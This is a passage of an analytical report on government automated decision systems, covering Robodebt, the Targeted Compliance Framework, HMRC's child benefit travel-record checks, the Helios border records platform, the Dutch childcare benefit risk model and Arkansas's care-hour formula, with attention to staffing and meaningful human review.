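One could object that staffing had little to do with the false debts. The scheme was fundamentally unlawful, so more reviewers applying the same rule would have produced the same debts more slowly.

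Staff carried out the 2015 programme manually, but it still greatly increased the use of averaging because they too relied on the tax data when people did not reply. In 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had DHS add a manual step before any averaging, but averaging continued. As in Michigan, officials who had to follow the averaging rule repeated the software's mistake.

But the compliance officers of 2014 had not worked under that rule. They had to find out what a person had earned in each fortnight. If getting the records took three hours per case (an invented but modest figure), the 866,857 planned reviews would have needed about 2.6 million hours, or some 1,600 people working for a year. Much of the forecast saving came from the government using averaging to skip this work. The legal fault was therefore closely connected to the lack of staff.

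Making the scheme lawful would not have been enough either. If Parliament had passed a law allowing averaging, the person in the example would still have been billed $6,435 after declaring everything correctly. The objection is sound against adding a human sign-off to an averaged debt, but not against the older kind of review, in which an officer had the time and the legal power to get the payslips.

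### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, a later Australian system, began with a better law than Robodebt. Since 2018, it has governed the "mutual obligations" that unemployed people must meet, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who miss them without a valid reason collect demerits and can eventually lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payments cancelled. After a cancellation, they must wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia makes the payments.

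Until April 2022, an official who found that a person had persistently missed obligations and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure had to impose the cancellation penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

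Nobody changed the software. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Officials did not consider the second question, and the system gave them no way to do so. An official had looked at each case but had not made the decision that the law now required.

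The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, far fewer than Robodebt did, but each person lost at least $1,430 at 2025 rates from the four-week wait alone. An official who had considered the second question might still have cancelled many of the payments, so the number of people who wrongly lost their income is unknown.

The mistake began with a misunderstanding inside DEWR. Its policy staff thought the lawyers drafting the amendment knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. The department told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it had not planned any changes to its processes. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error.

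DEWR's secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 but did not formally notify the Ombudsman until December. After the July pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related provision, and the department did not pause those cancellations until late September.

The 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the secretary had still not issued one. DEWR said it had delayed the framework after the Robodebt commission reported, so that it would fit with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have issued a framework and revised it later.

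In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte finished reviewing the computer system and could not give assurance about the integrity of the decisions it produced. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the agencies had fixed the errors, and that staff who make such decisions receive yearly training in exercising discretion. Welfare advocates were calling the affair "Robodebt 2.0", according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025).

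The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) followed in December. It covers redress for the people affected and oversight of the private employment services that make some of the earlier decisions. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promised details of a compensation process for early 2026. It also said that reductions and cancellations would stay on hold until it could clearly demonstrate that the process behind them was lawful.

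## Britain: child benefit stopped on travel records, and border records staff could not correct

The hypothetical mother in Leeds lost her Child Benefit over a flight she never took, because HMRC stopped the payments before anyone looked for signs that she still lived in Britain. When HMRC first tried using the travel records in 2024, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for each person on the list before contacting anybody. HMRC moved that check to the end of the process when it expanded the scheme in August 2025, mainly because the available staff could not carry out the check.

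### The 2024 pilot

HMRC obtained the travel records under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot first. It sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline records and identified 4,262 people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office advised HMRC to treat the records only as a starting point for enquiries.

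Staff removed 79 people in routine checks and looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers report wages and deduct tax. Someone who drew a British wage during or after the supposed absence had probably not emigrated. Staff had to use some judgement, because a person living abroad can still receive a company pension or a director's salary. The check did not help the self-employed, whom PAYE does not cover. It cleared 527 people, about 12% of the matches, who kept their payments and never received a letter.

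HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. The pilot had 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. That works out at about 24 new enquiries a month for each investigator.

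HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately. But the remaining 39%, or 1,411 people, were entitled to the money, even though experienced staff had handled the cases at a moderate pace. At the same rate, about 9,200 of the 23,794 suspensions in 2025 would have affected eligible families, but the actual number was much higher.

### Why HMRC moved the payroll check

HMRC had planned to run the larger scheme with experienced compliance staff from tax credits, an older benefit that closed in April 2025. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for these workers and moved it to the end of the enquiry, by which time the claimant would already have lost income. In November 2025 HMRC told MPs that it had removed the check to streamline the process, according to a summary of its letter by Beyond the Vote (2025),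 a website that follows parliamentary business. HMRC later told the auditors that staffing was the main reason.

Officials made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. They felt free to do so without asking anyone more senior, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. HMRC considered the change an internal matter and did not tell the government board that oversees this kind of data sharing, which gave its final approval in July. An internal audit in December found that nobody had formally assessed the risks.

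In a second, accidental change, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as before, so HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun.

HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), who it believes were the majority. The form grew from 14 questions in the pilot to more than 70, in a 14-page letter, which gave the temporary staff more to read. Some claimants who move to Europe remain eligible under the treaty on Britain's departure from the EU, and HMRC needed more information to identify them. But it sent the long version to everyone who had travelled to the EEA, whatever their nationality, without testing it or consulting its own customer service specialists.

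### How ordinary trips produced wrong flags

Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving the country, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its data on arrivals. The match therefore had no border records to check the airlines' advance passenger lists against. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family on these lists had stayed in Britain because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other claimants had booked business trips, then changed their plans without cancelling the outward flight.

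People who did travel could seem never to have come back. The match covered only flights, so someone who flew to Paris and returned by train had a departure and no return. This was a particular problem in Northern Ireland, where a parent could fly from Belfast to Spain, fly back to Dublin in the Republic of Ireland and drive home across the land border. British records would then show only the departure. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and eventually confirmed 744 of them, or 90%, as eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks (2026)).

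The longer search period caused further errors. Some enquiries concerned children born after the supposed absence, and some travel records belonged to the wrong person. The payroll check could have caught many of these mistakes. If the parent in Belfast had a job there, an official with access to PAYE could have seen the wages and closed the case without writing to anyone.

### Autumn 2025

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and early September, then increased the number rapidly. It became aware of the problems around the middle of October, as calls rose and MPs and journalists took up claimants' cases. In its busiest week, which began on 20 October, it opened 5,240 enquiries. The government had paid for 180 extra staff to work on fraud and error in Child Benefit and childcare services. If all 180 had worked only on this scheme, each would have received about 29 new cases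 that week, more than a pilot investigator received in a month.

HMRC was slow to notice the harm partly because it had no direct measure of what claimants were going through. It counted compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. The phone calls were a better warning, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 of them between August 2025 and February 2026.

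At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries and had its staff work on the existing ones. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to send evidence and set up a dedicated team to answer calls. Claimants could confirm over the phone that they were eligible, without any documents. HMRC also trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

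Staff then cleared cases much faster. According to Marks, the number of claimants confirmed as eligible rose from 2,500 at the end of October to 10,800 at the end of November. The quick retraining also raises doubt about the decision in May, because temporary staff could do a simplified version of the check, and HMRC could have offered it to them before it stopped anyone's money. However, HMRC considers the simplified check less robust than the original and more likely to favour the claimant, so some ineligible people probably passed it.

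### How many eligible families lost payments

In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants, 71% of the total, by the end of December (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). Five months later the National Audit Office said in a press release that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. Neither figure reliably shows how many eligible families lost payments.

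The lower figure leaves out the people cleared by the payroll check. HMRC had confirmed 8,829 claimants as eligible through its enquiries and restored payments to another 5,327 because payroll records showed that they worked in Britain. It had suspended payments to both groups:

8,829 + 5,327 = 14,156

The figure of 17,048 was too high because HMRC had mistakenly included cases it had assessed but never opened. HMRC admitted this in March 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected count of eligible claimants at the end of December is 12,800, and about 10,000 enquiries were still open then, not the 5,600 HMRC had reported. By 27 July 2026, staff had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible, roughly 60% of everyone whose payments HMRC had stopped.

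These decisions contain some errors in both directions. Some of the people who confirmed their eligibility by phone may have been living abroad. HMRC also ended the claims of people who did not answer, some of whom may have been eligible. In January it said that the claimants in its open cases had not responded to letters or calls and that it deemed them to have left the country. The number of claimants it classed as ineligible rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, so many of them had probably never replied.

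Most of those people may well have emigrated, since a family still in Britain has a strong reason to respond when its income stops. But failing to reply is weaker evidence than a foreign address, as Michigan's unanswered questionnaires showed. HMRC has since reversed some decisions after claimants asked it to look again, and by July the number of ineligible claimants had fallen to 9,300.

### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

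To compare the two stages, the auditors included everyone whose match HMRC had investigated, regardless of when the payroll check took place. The figures below are from April 2026, when about 3% of the rollout cases were still open. The percentages of eligible people are calculated from the auditors' counts.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experienced | Temporary |
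| Travel records searched | 12 months | Five years |
| Original place of the payroll check | Before any contact | End of the enquiry |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Eligible people among those suspended | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Investigated matches confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |

HMRC attributes the fall from 54% to 38% to its decision to accept confirmation by phone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. The longer search period may also have produced weaker matches, but nobody has measured how much each change contributed. Moving the payroll check does not by itself explain the fall, because both percentages include the people it cleared.

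The timing of the check mattered more for the eligible families. The 527 people it cleared in the pilot lost nothing, while the 5,327 it cleared in the rollout had already gone without payments. If HMRC had run even the simplified check first, it would have stopped payments to 18,467 people instead of 23,794, and 48% of them would have been eligible instead of 59%. More than a third of the eligible families would have been spared. Most of the others could have kept their payments only if HMRC had asked for evidence before stopping them.

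### HMRC's defence

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. Staff suspended payments manually, following guidance, and read what claimants sent before making a final decision. But an official who stopped a payment in September 2025 had little evidence beyond the travel match, because the step that would have supplied more came later. With so little to check, the official's decision came close to nominal review.

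Before the rollout, HMRC recognised that the scheme would catch some eligible people. It expected them to face a "small additional administrational burden", and thought this better than making every claimant reconfirm their eligibility. This reasoning has some merit, since the enquiries reached about 0.3% of the families on Child Benefit, but it does not justify stopping the payments before anyone had replied.

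HMRC also pointed to the low number of complaints and its small compensation bill. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, so the total is a poor measure of how many families struggled. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time eligible claimants had waited to get their payments back.

The scheme found many people who should not have been receiving the benefit. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, less than half the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. When the auditors reported, HMRC had not yet calculated the cost of correcting the errors.

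The auditors still praised the use of travel data as innovative and said this experience should not deter HMRC from trying new methods. They recommended that HMRC identify the staff a scheme needs and, if those staff are not available, reassess the risks, costs and benefits before going ahead. If HMRC had done this in May 2025, it would have had to choose between a smaller rollout, a delay and the simpler check it ended up adopting in October.

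### Parliament and the 2026 redesign

The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported that the Treasury Committee had called HMRC's approach "cavalier" in November 2025. In March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, published a broader report on the use of data analytics against fraud and error. The committee was concerned that the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it used these methods appropriately.

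After the auditors reported in June, the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, praised HMRC for the pilot but was more cautious about the rollout, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. The committee also opened an inquiry into the scheme and invited written evidence until 3 July (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026). The committee does not appear to have published its findings yet.

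HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and put the payroll check back at the start of the process. It suspends payments to claimants who miss the new one-month deadline for evidence, then gives them another month before deciding whether to end the claim. HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, and since April claimants have been able to send documents online. The match includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. It excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic, and cases where the child was born after the parent's absence.

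HMRC also limited new enquiries to 50 a week at first, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. In the second half of April it raised the number to 100 a week and began to bring in experienced compliance officers. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so the weekly number must have risen far above 100 by then.

Staff had closed only about 650 of those cases and found almost half of these claimants ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on the first rollout's 39%. The final rate could be quite different, because the rate so far depends on which cases closed first. In the first rollout, HMRC had found only 8% of claimants in closed cases ineligible by the end of December, before it had dealt with most of the people who had not replied.

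HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast over five years. To make up some of the difference, it is considering extending the period over which it looks for absences, with safeguards for people whose time abroad came before their claim. It has shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions, which has tried machine learning in its reviews of Universal Credit and is considering using travel records too.

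### Helios: border records that officers could not correct

British border officers sometimes could not get a record changed even when they recognised that it was wrong. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border information platform with Helios, which lets officers search watchlists held in separate systems. The Border Force developed Helios with the defence company BAE Systems, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*.

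Under the old platform, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. Helios users could not amend a record and had to report the error to whichever body owned the original data. But the Home Office launched Helios without a dedicated way to report errors, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, by the Information Commissioner's Office.

In the first ten days, some staff still sent correction requests, 87 in all, to the team that had previously handled errors, which could no longer change the records. Staff had also been told to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. The Home Office later acknowledged that some officers may have reported nothing because they did not know how to. Officers were detecting wrong flags, but the chance of correcting them (*a* in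 the formula for remaining errors) was close to zero.

The Home Office introduced a temporary online form on 25 October 2025, almost 13 months after the launch. Officers use it to report problems, giving a reference number so that staff can find the record and correct or delete it. By March 2026 officers had reported more than 6,500 problems, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

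That is at least 40 reports a day, compared with about nine a day in the first ten days of Helios. Some of the later reports probably concerned errors that had built up over the year. But the increase suggests that the Home Office could not have judged the quality of its records from the few complaints that reached the old team.

The regulator found that incorrect records had led officers to wrongly detain people for additional checks, though it did not say how many. According to Infosecurity Magazine, none of those people had complained to the Home Office, perhaps because nobody had told them the real reason for the delay. They could hardly have asked the Home Office to correct a record they did not know about, so they depended on the officers to report the error.

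In November 2026 the regulator reprimanded the Home Office for failing to keep personal data accurate and for launching Helios without suitable measures to correct that data. It considered a reprimand proportionate given the steps the Home Office had since taken. The online form is still temporary, and the regulator has told the Home Office that the permanent arrangement must allow staff to identify and correct errors without delay.

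## The Netherlands: childcare benefit reviews without reasons or discretion

Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims had more formal power than the British border officers, who could recognise a wrong record in Helios but not change it. The Dutch officials could phone a parent, ask for documents and raise, lower or stop a payment. But they did not know why the computer had selected a claim, and until October 2019 they applied the law so strictly that a small defect could cost a family its benefit for the whole year. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

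### Benefits paid before anyone checked

The Netherlands reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The share depends on income, ranging from 96% for the poorest families to 33.3% for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty. Parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

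The tax authority's Benefits division pays an advance within eight weeks, usually before anyone has checked the claim, and works out the final entitlement afterwards. If the advance was too high, the parents must repay the difference. Paying in advance gets money to families quickly, but an unnoticed mistake in January can become a large debt a year later.

From 2011, politicians put more pressure on the division to fight fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Amnesty, drawing on a 2020 parliamentary inquiry, adds that the authority had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. This gave the authority a reason to pursue a debt even if the accusation was wrong.

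### How the model chose claims

From April 2013 to November 2019, a "risk classification model" ranked new applications and changes to existing claims every month before payment. It was trained on earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The more a claim resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its score came to the maximum of 1.

Reviewers received the highest-scoring claims. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that these were the top 100, while the Benefits division said it used a threshold of 0.8 and topped up the selection with the next highest-scoring claims. The division later counted about 26,000 selected childcare claims, or roughly 330 a month.

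The model used several dozen inputs. An official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, includes the distance from home to the childcare centre, house moves, outstanding debts and the number of people registered at the address. Income was another input from at least March 2016, and a higher income lowered the score, according to the magazine Linda.nl. The model also considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen and the age of their citizen service number, which indicated how long they had been in the country.

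The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, told parliament that the model had disproportionately selected people who were single, had low incomes or were not Dutch. Foreign citizenship alone could never get a claim selected, but the ministry could not say how much any one input had raised a score because the inputs affected one another. Only 23% of selected applicants had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients, according to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. In 9% of selected cases, compared with 1% overall, the child was not registered at the applicant's home, which, unlike being single, is a plausible sign of a mistaken claim.

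The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but the model used Dutch nationality instead of residence status. The Benefits division dropped this input in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Computable reported that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other misuse of nationality data. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and had no correction for bias.

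The model also learned from reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer rejected a claim over a small unpaid contribution, that claim could become an example of an incorrect claim, and the model would then flag more families like that one.

### What reviewers saw and did

Reviewers could not see which inputs had produced a high score. The tax authority told the regulator that the employee handling a case "does not know why" the system had selected it. If the reviewer had known that the reason was an unusually long distance to the childcare centre, a phone call might have settled it. Without a reason, reviewers had to check the claim against all the legal conditions, such as the parents' working hours and their own contribution. They decided for themselves whether to ask for a few documents or for full evidence covering a longer period. A broad check is more likely than a targeted one to find some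 small defect.

Accounts differ on whether payments stopped during the review. Amnesty reports that selection for review immediately suspended them. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the Benefits division's successor, new applicants had to wait for their first payment, but people who had asked for a change kept receiving the old amount until the review ended.

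Reviewers reduced or stopped 60% to 70% of the selected claims. That rate depended partly on what reviewers counted as an error and on what they did when parents failed to reply, so it does not by itself show that the model was accurate. The study examined 100 childcare claims that staff had stopped after the model selected them. Staff had written to 92 of these parents for evidence, and 88 had sent no reply or an incomplete one. Only 6 of the 88 got a reminder. The law required staff to send a reminder and give parents another chance to respond before stopping a benefit. In some work processes, staff sent the reminder and stopped the payment at the same time.

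Officials made every decision, so the ministry could say the model involved no automated decision-making. This distinction matters under Dutch and European rules on meaningful human intervention.

### A year's benefit for one missed payment

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) described the strict reading of the law in a letter to parliament. If a reviewer found that some information was missing, or that the parents had left a small part of their contribution unpaid, the authority treated the whole claim as unjustified. It then stopped the benefit, demanded the money back, or both. According to Amnesty, the authority could do this over a missing signature on the childcare contract.

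Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €12,000 in a year, and the state covers 96%:

benefit: €11,520

parents' contribution: €480, or €40 a month

The parents miss one monthly payment of €40. One proportionate response would be to recalculate the benefit on the costs that remain:

96% × €11,960 = €11,481.60

overpayment: €38.40

Under the strict reading they owe the full €11,520, 300 times as much. A high-income family with the same costs and the same missed €40 would owe €3,996, because it had received less benefit. The rule therefore took the most from the families least able to pay.

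Both debts are above €3,000. According to Amnesty, when parents already labelled as fraudsters owed more than this, the authority assumed without checking that they had acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence". These parents could no longer get a repayment plan based on what they could afford, and some fell below the subsistence minimum. Officials applied the label to 3,085 (12%) of the 26,054 childcare claims the model selected, but to fewer than 1% of the rent benefit claims selected. The 2024 study suggests that the debt threshold may explain the difference.

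### Investigations of whole groups

Some parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. From 2013 a team called CAF looked for "facilitators" who might be organising false claims, such as the owner of a childminding agency. After an investigation, the Benefits division could decide to review the claims of all the parents involved. People ran these investigations and decided whom to pursue.

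The searches were sometimes very broad. In January 2014 the division received a tip about false tax deductions in the returns of 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, it retrieved data on all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could not establish why. The division's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and the tax authority later called the search disproportionate. The tax authority also said that no further investigation of the group had followed, but the regulator could not confirm this. A month later the division ran a similar search on 363 Bulgarian applicants.

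The junior minister told parliament in December 2021 that CAF had not used the risk model. Four months later a new junior minister corrected this, saying that staff had added the model's scores to the information behind some CAF investigations. According to the 2024 study, the accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with other investigators had not directly caused anyone's benefit to be cut or stopped.

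### Which cause did the most harm

The model did not select most of the recognised victims. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for childcare or rent benefit reviews, about 5,500 had been recognised as victims by January 2024. That is roughly 13% of the 43,000 parents the government has now recognised, though the share may have risen since that count. Some of the 5,500 may have become victims through an earlier or later review unrelated to the model.

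Reviewers also do not seem to have treated the model's selections more harshly. The 2024 study compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways, matched by outcome. Leaving aside files chosen because the parent was a known victim, 146 of 500 childcare applicants in the model group turned out to be recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. The benefits service's own staff read the files, but two outside professors validated the design and results. However, the other childcare claims had also been singled out as high-risk because the amounts were large, so the study cannot show how much better off unselected applicants were.

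The strict reading probably did the most damage, because it could leave a family with a ruinous debt however the family had been selected. With proportionate corrections, the family in the example would have lost only €38.40, even if the model had selected it for a bad reason. The model and the group investigations also exposed foreign, single and poorer parents to the strict rule more often than others, which would have been unfair even if every debt had been small. Amnesty's report concentrates on the model but does not attribute all the harm to it.

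### Why the errors went uncorrected

Reviewers had some discretion. They could mark a parent for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to manual review, and their guidance was unclear about when to do so. They applied the mark in 233 of the 600 sampled childcare claims that the model had selected. Families most needed discretion over how much a claim was reduced, but under the strict reading reviewers did not reduce a claim in proportion to the defect they had found.

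Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim, or which document was missing, often got no answer, which made it hard to put together a file for an appeal. In the Netherlands, the agency itself must first decide an objection before the case can go to court. The 93,000 claims the model selected led to only 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. Yet people who challenged a decision had a reasonable chance of success. In the sample of 600 childcare claims, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. Amnesty describes other cases that dragged on for years while families fell into poverty or bankruptcy.

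Outside bodies had incomplete information too. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the Benefits division withdrew that statement in April 2019. By then an employee had deleted searches that sorted applicants by nationality, so the regulator could not find out how often staff had run them.

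The courts upheld the strict reading for a long time, though they might have ended it much sooner. A parent who appealed over a missed €40 payment could therefore prove that everything else was in order and still lose. Amnesty, citing the 2020 inquiry *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), writes that for many years parents had no chance of proving their innocence.

The Benefits division permanently shut down the model in July 2020. The division's successor no longer combines reminders with stopped payments. It has also deleted "deviating treatment" marks more than a year old and tightened the criteria for new ones. By the end of 2024, it was testing another selection model, for rent benefit.

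### Compensation and its own backlog

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims, who each get at least €30,000. By February 2026 all recognised victims had received a full assessment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), but about 7,400 parents had objections pending against the result.

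*Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) reports that the average payment after this assessment was more than €40,000. If that average covers all recognised parents, the payments come to at least €1.7 billion. That total excludes compensation for further losses, payments to children and the cost of running the operation.

The repair operation has had its own shortage of reviewers. Parents can claim for further damage, such as the loss of a home or job. By March 2026 about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had been paid. Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that assesses actual losses. The committee would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked these parents to switch to one of two faster routes, which use standard amounts.

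One of those routes is also too slow to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, the foundation that runs it, was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would settle about 4,500 more by the deadline, instead of about 10,000. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible, set up a task force to add capacity.

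The operation also seems to have made many errors in the parents' favour. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported that seven people closely involved in the assessments had told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims was delayed as a result. The ministry is not asking for the money back. If the estimate is right, the model's share of the genuine victims would be higher than 13%, but probably below a quarter.

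On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children of one victim, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the partisan news site Dagelijkse Standaard. Over eight benefit years the authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother, some of it rightly. From 2017 to 2022 it seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax.

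The children had already received fixed payments of €6,000 to €8,000 each. The court did not regard these as compensation for their actual losses. But it called the family's case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own claims. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the ruling to the government on behalf of three parties in parliament, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If many more children sue, somebody will have to assess each family's losses individually, and the standard amounts were meant to avoid that slow work.

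## Arkansas and Idaho: care allocations set by formula

Unlike the Dutch officials, who mostly judged families from paperwork without knowing why the computer had picked them, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled people at home and could see how much help they needed. But from 2016 a formula decided how many hours of care the state would pay for. Idaho used a different formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities.

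Both programmes are part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund together. Medicaid covers nursing homes and similar institutions, but a state can get federal permission, called a waiver, to pay for care at home instead. Home care usually costs less. Arkansas estimated the average cost per person at about $18,000 at home and $50,000 in an institution, according to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state.

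### When nurses set the hours

Until 2013, a nurse in Arkansas visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours a week an aide should come. In practice, the limit was 48 hours for older people and 56 for younger disabled people. The state then introduced an assessment with more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours.

Nurses lost that power in January 2016, when the state merged its two home care programmes into one called ARChoices. They still asked the questions, but software calculated the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved the merger on the understanding that the state would allocate care with an "objective tool".

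### From answers to hours

The method, called Resource Utilization Groups, came from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 of the items in the assessment affected the result. For example, a nurse scored how much help someone needed to use the toilet, from 0 for none to 6 for total dependence. The software combined such scores with diagnoses and treatments and followed a flowchart to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours of care.

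The formula set the ratio of care between groups, so one might get two or three times as much as another, but the state chose the actual hours. Legal Aid says the state admitted in court papers that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

On a handful of items, a score of 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance") could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. Nurses therefore still influenced the hours, but they did not know how the formula worked and could not tell which scores would make such a large difference.

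Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting the maximum of 56 hours. An aide came in the morning to help her out of bed, into the bathroom and with breakfast, then returned at lunch and in the evening. Her condition had not improved when an assessor visited in 2016, but the computer allotted her 32 hours:

before: 56 ÷ 7 = 8 hours a day

after: 32 ÷ 7 = about 4 hours 34 minutes a day

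loss: 24 hours a week, or 43%

Dobbs pleaded with the assessor, who had no power to change the number. Dobbs then had to choose between things like trips to church and a clean house.

### What the lawsuits revealed

Nurses told recipients that the computer had made the decision, according to Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid. Nurses could not correct an allocation even when they noticed it was wrong. In one case, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A nurse setting the hours would have been unlikely to treat that answer as a sign of good health.

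The nurses' superiors could not explain the results either. The director of the division that ran the programme and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the formula. They knew of nobody in the department who could explain it, Legal Aid reports.

Legal Aid sued the state in federal court in 2016 on behalf of two recipients, Ethel Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood. In court, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the president of interRAI, to work out a recipient's group from the assessment report. Fries went through Jacobs's answers, and after a break a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state agreed to restore Jacobs's hours.

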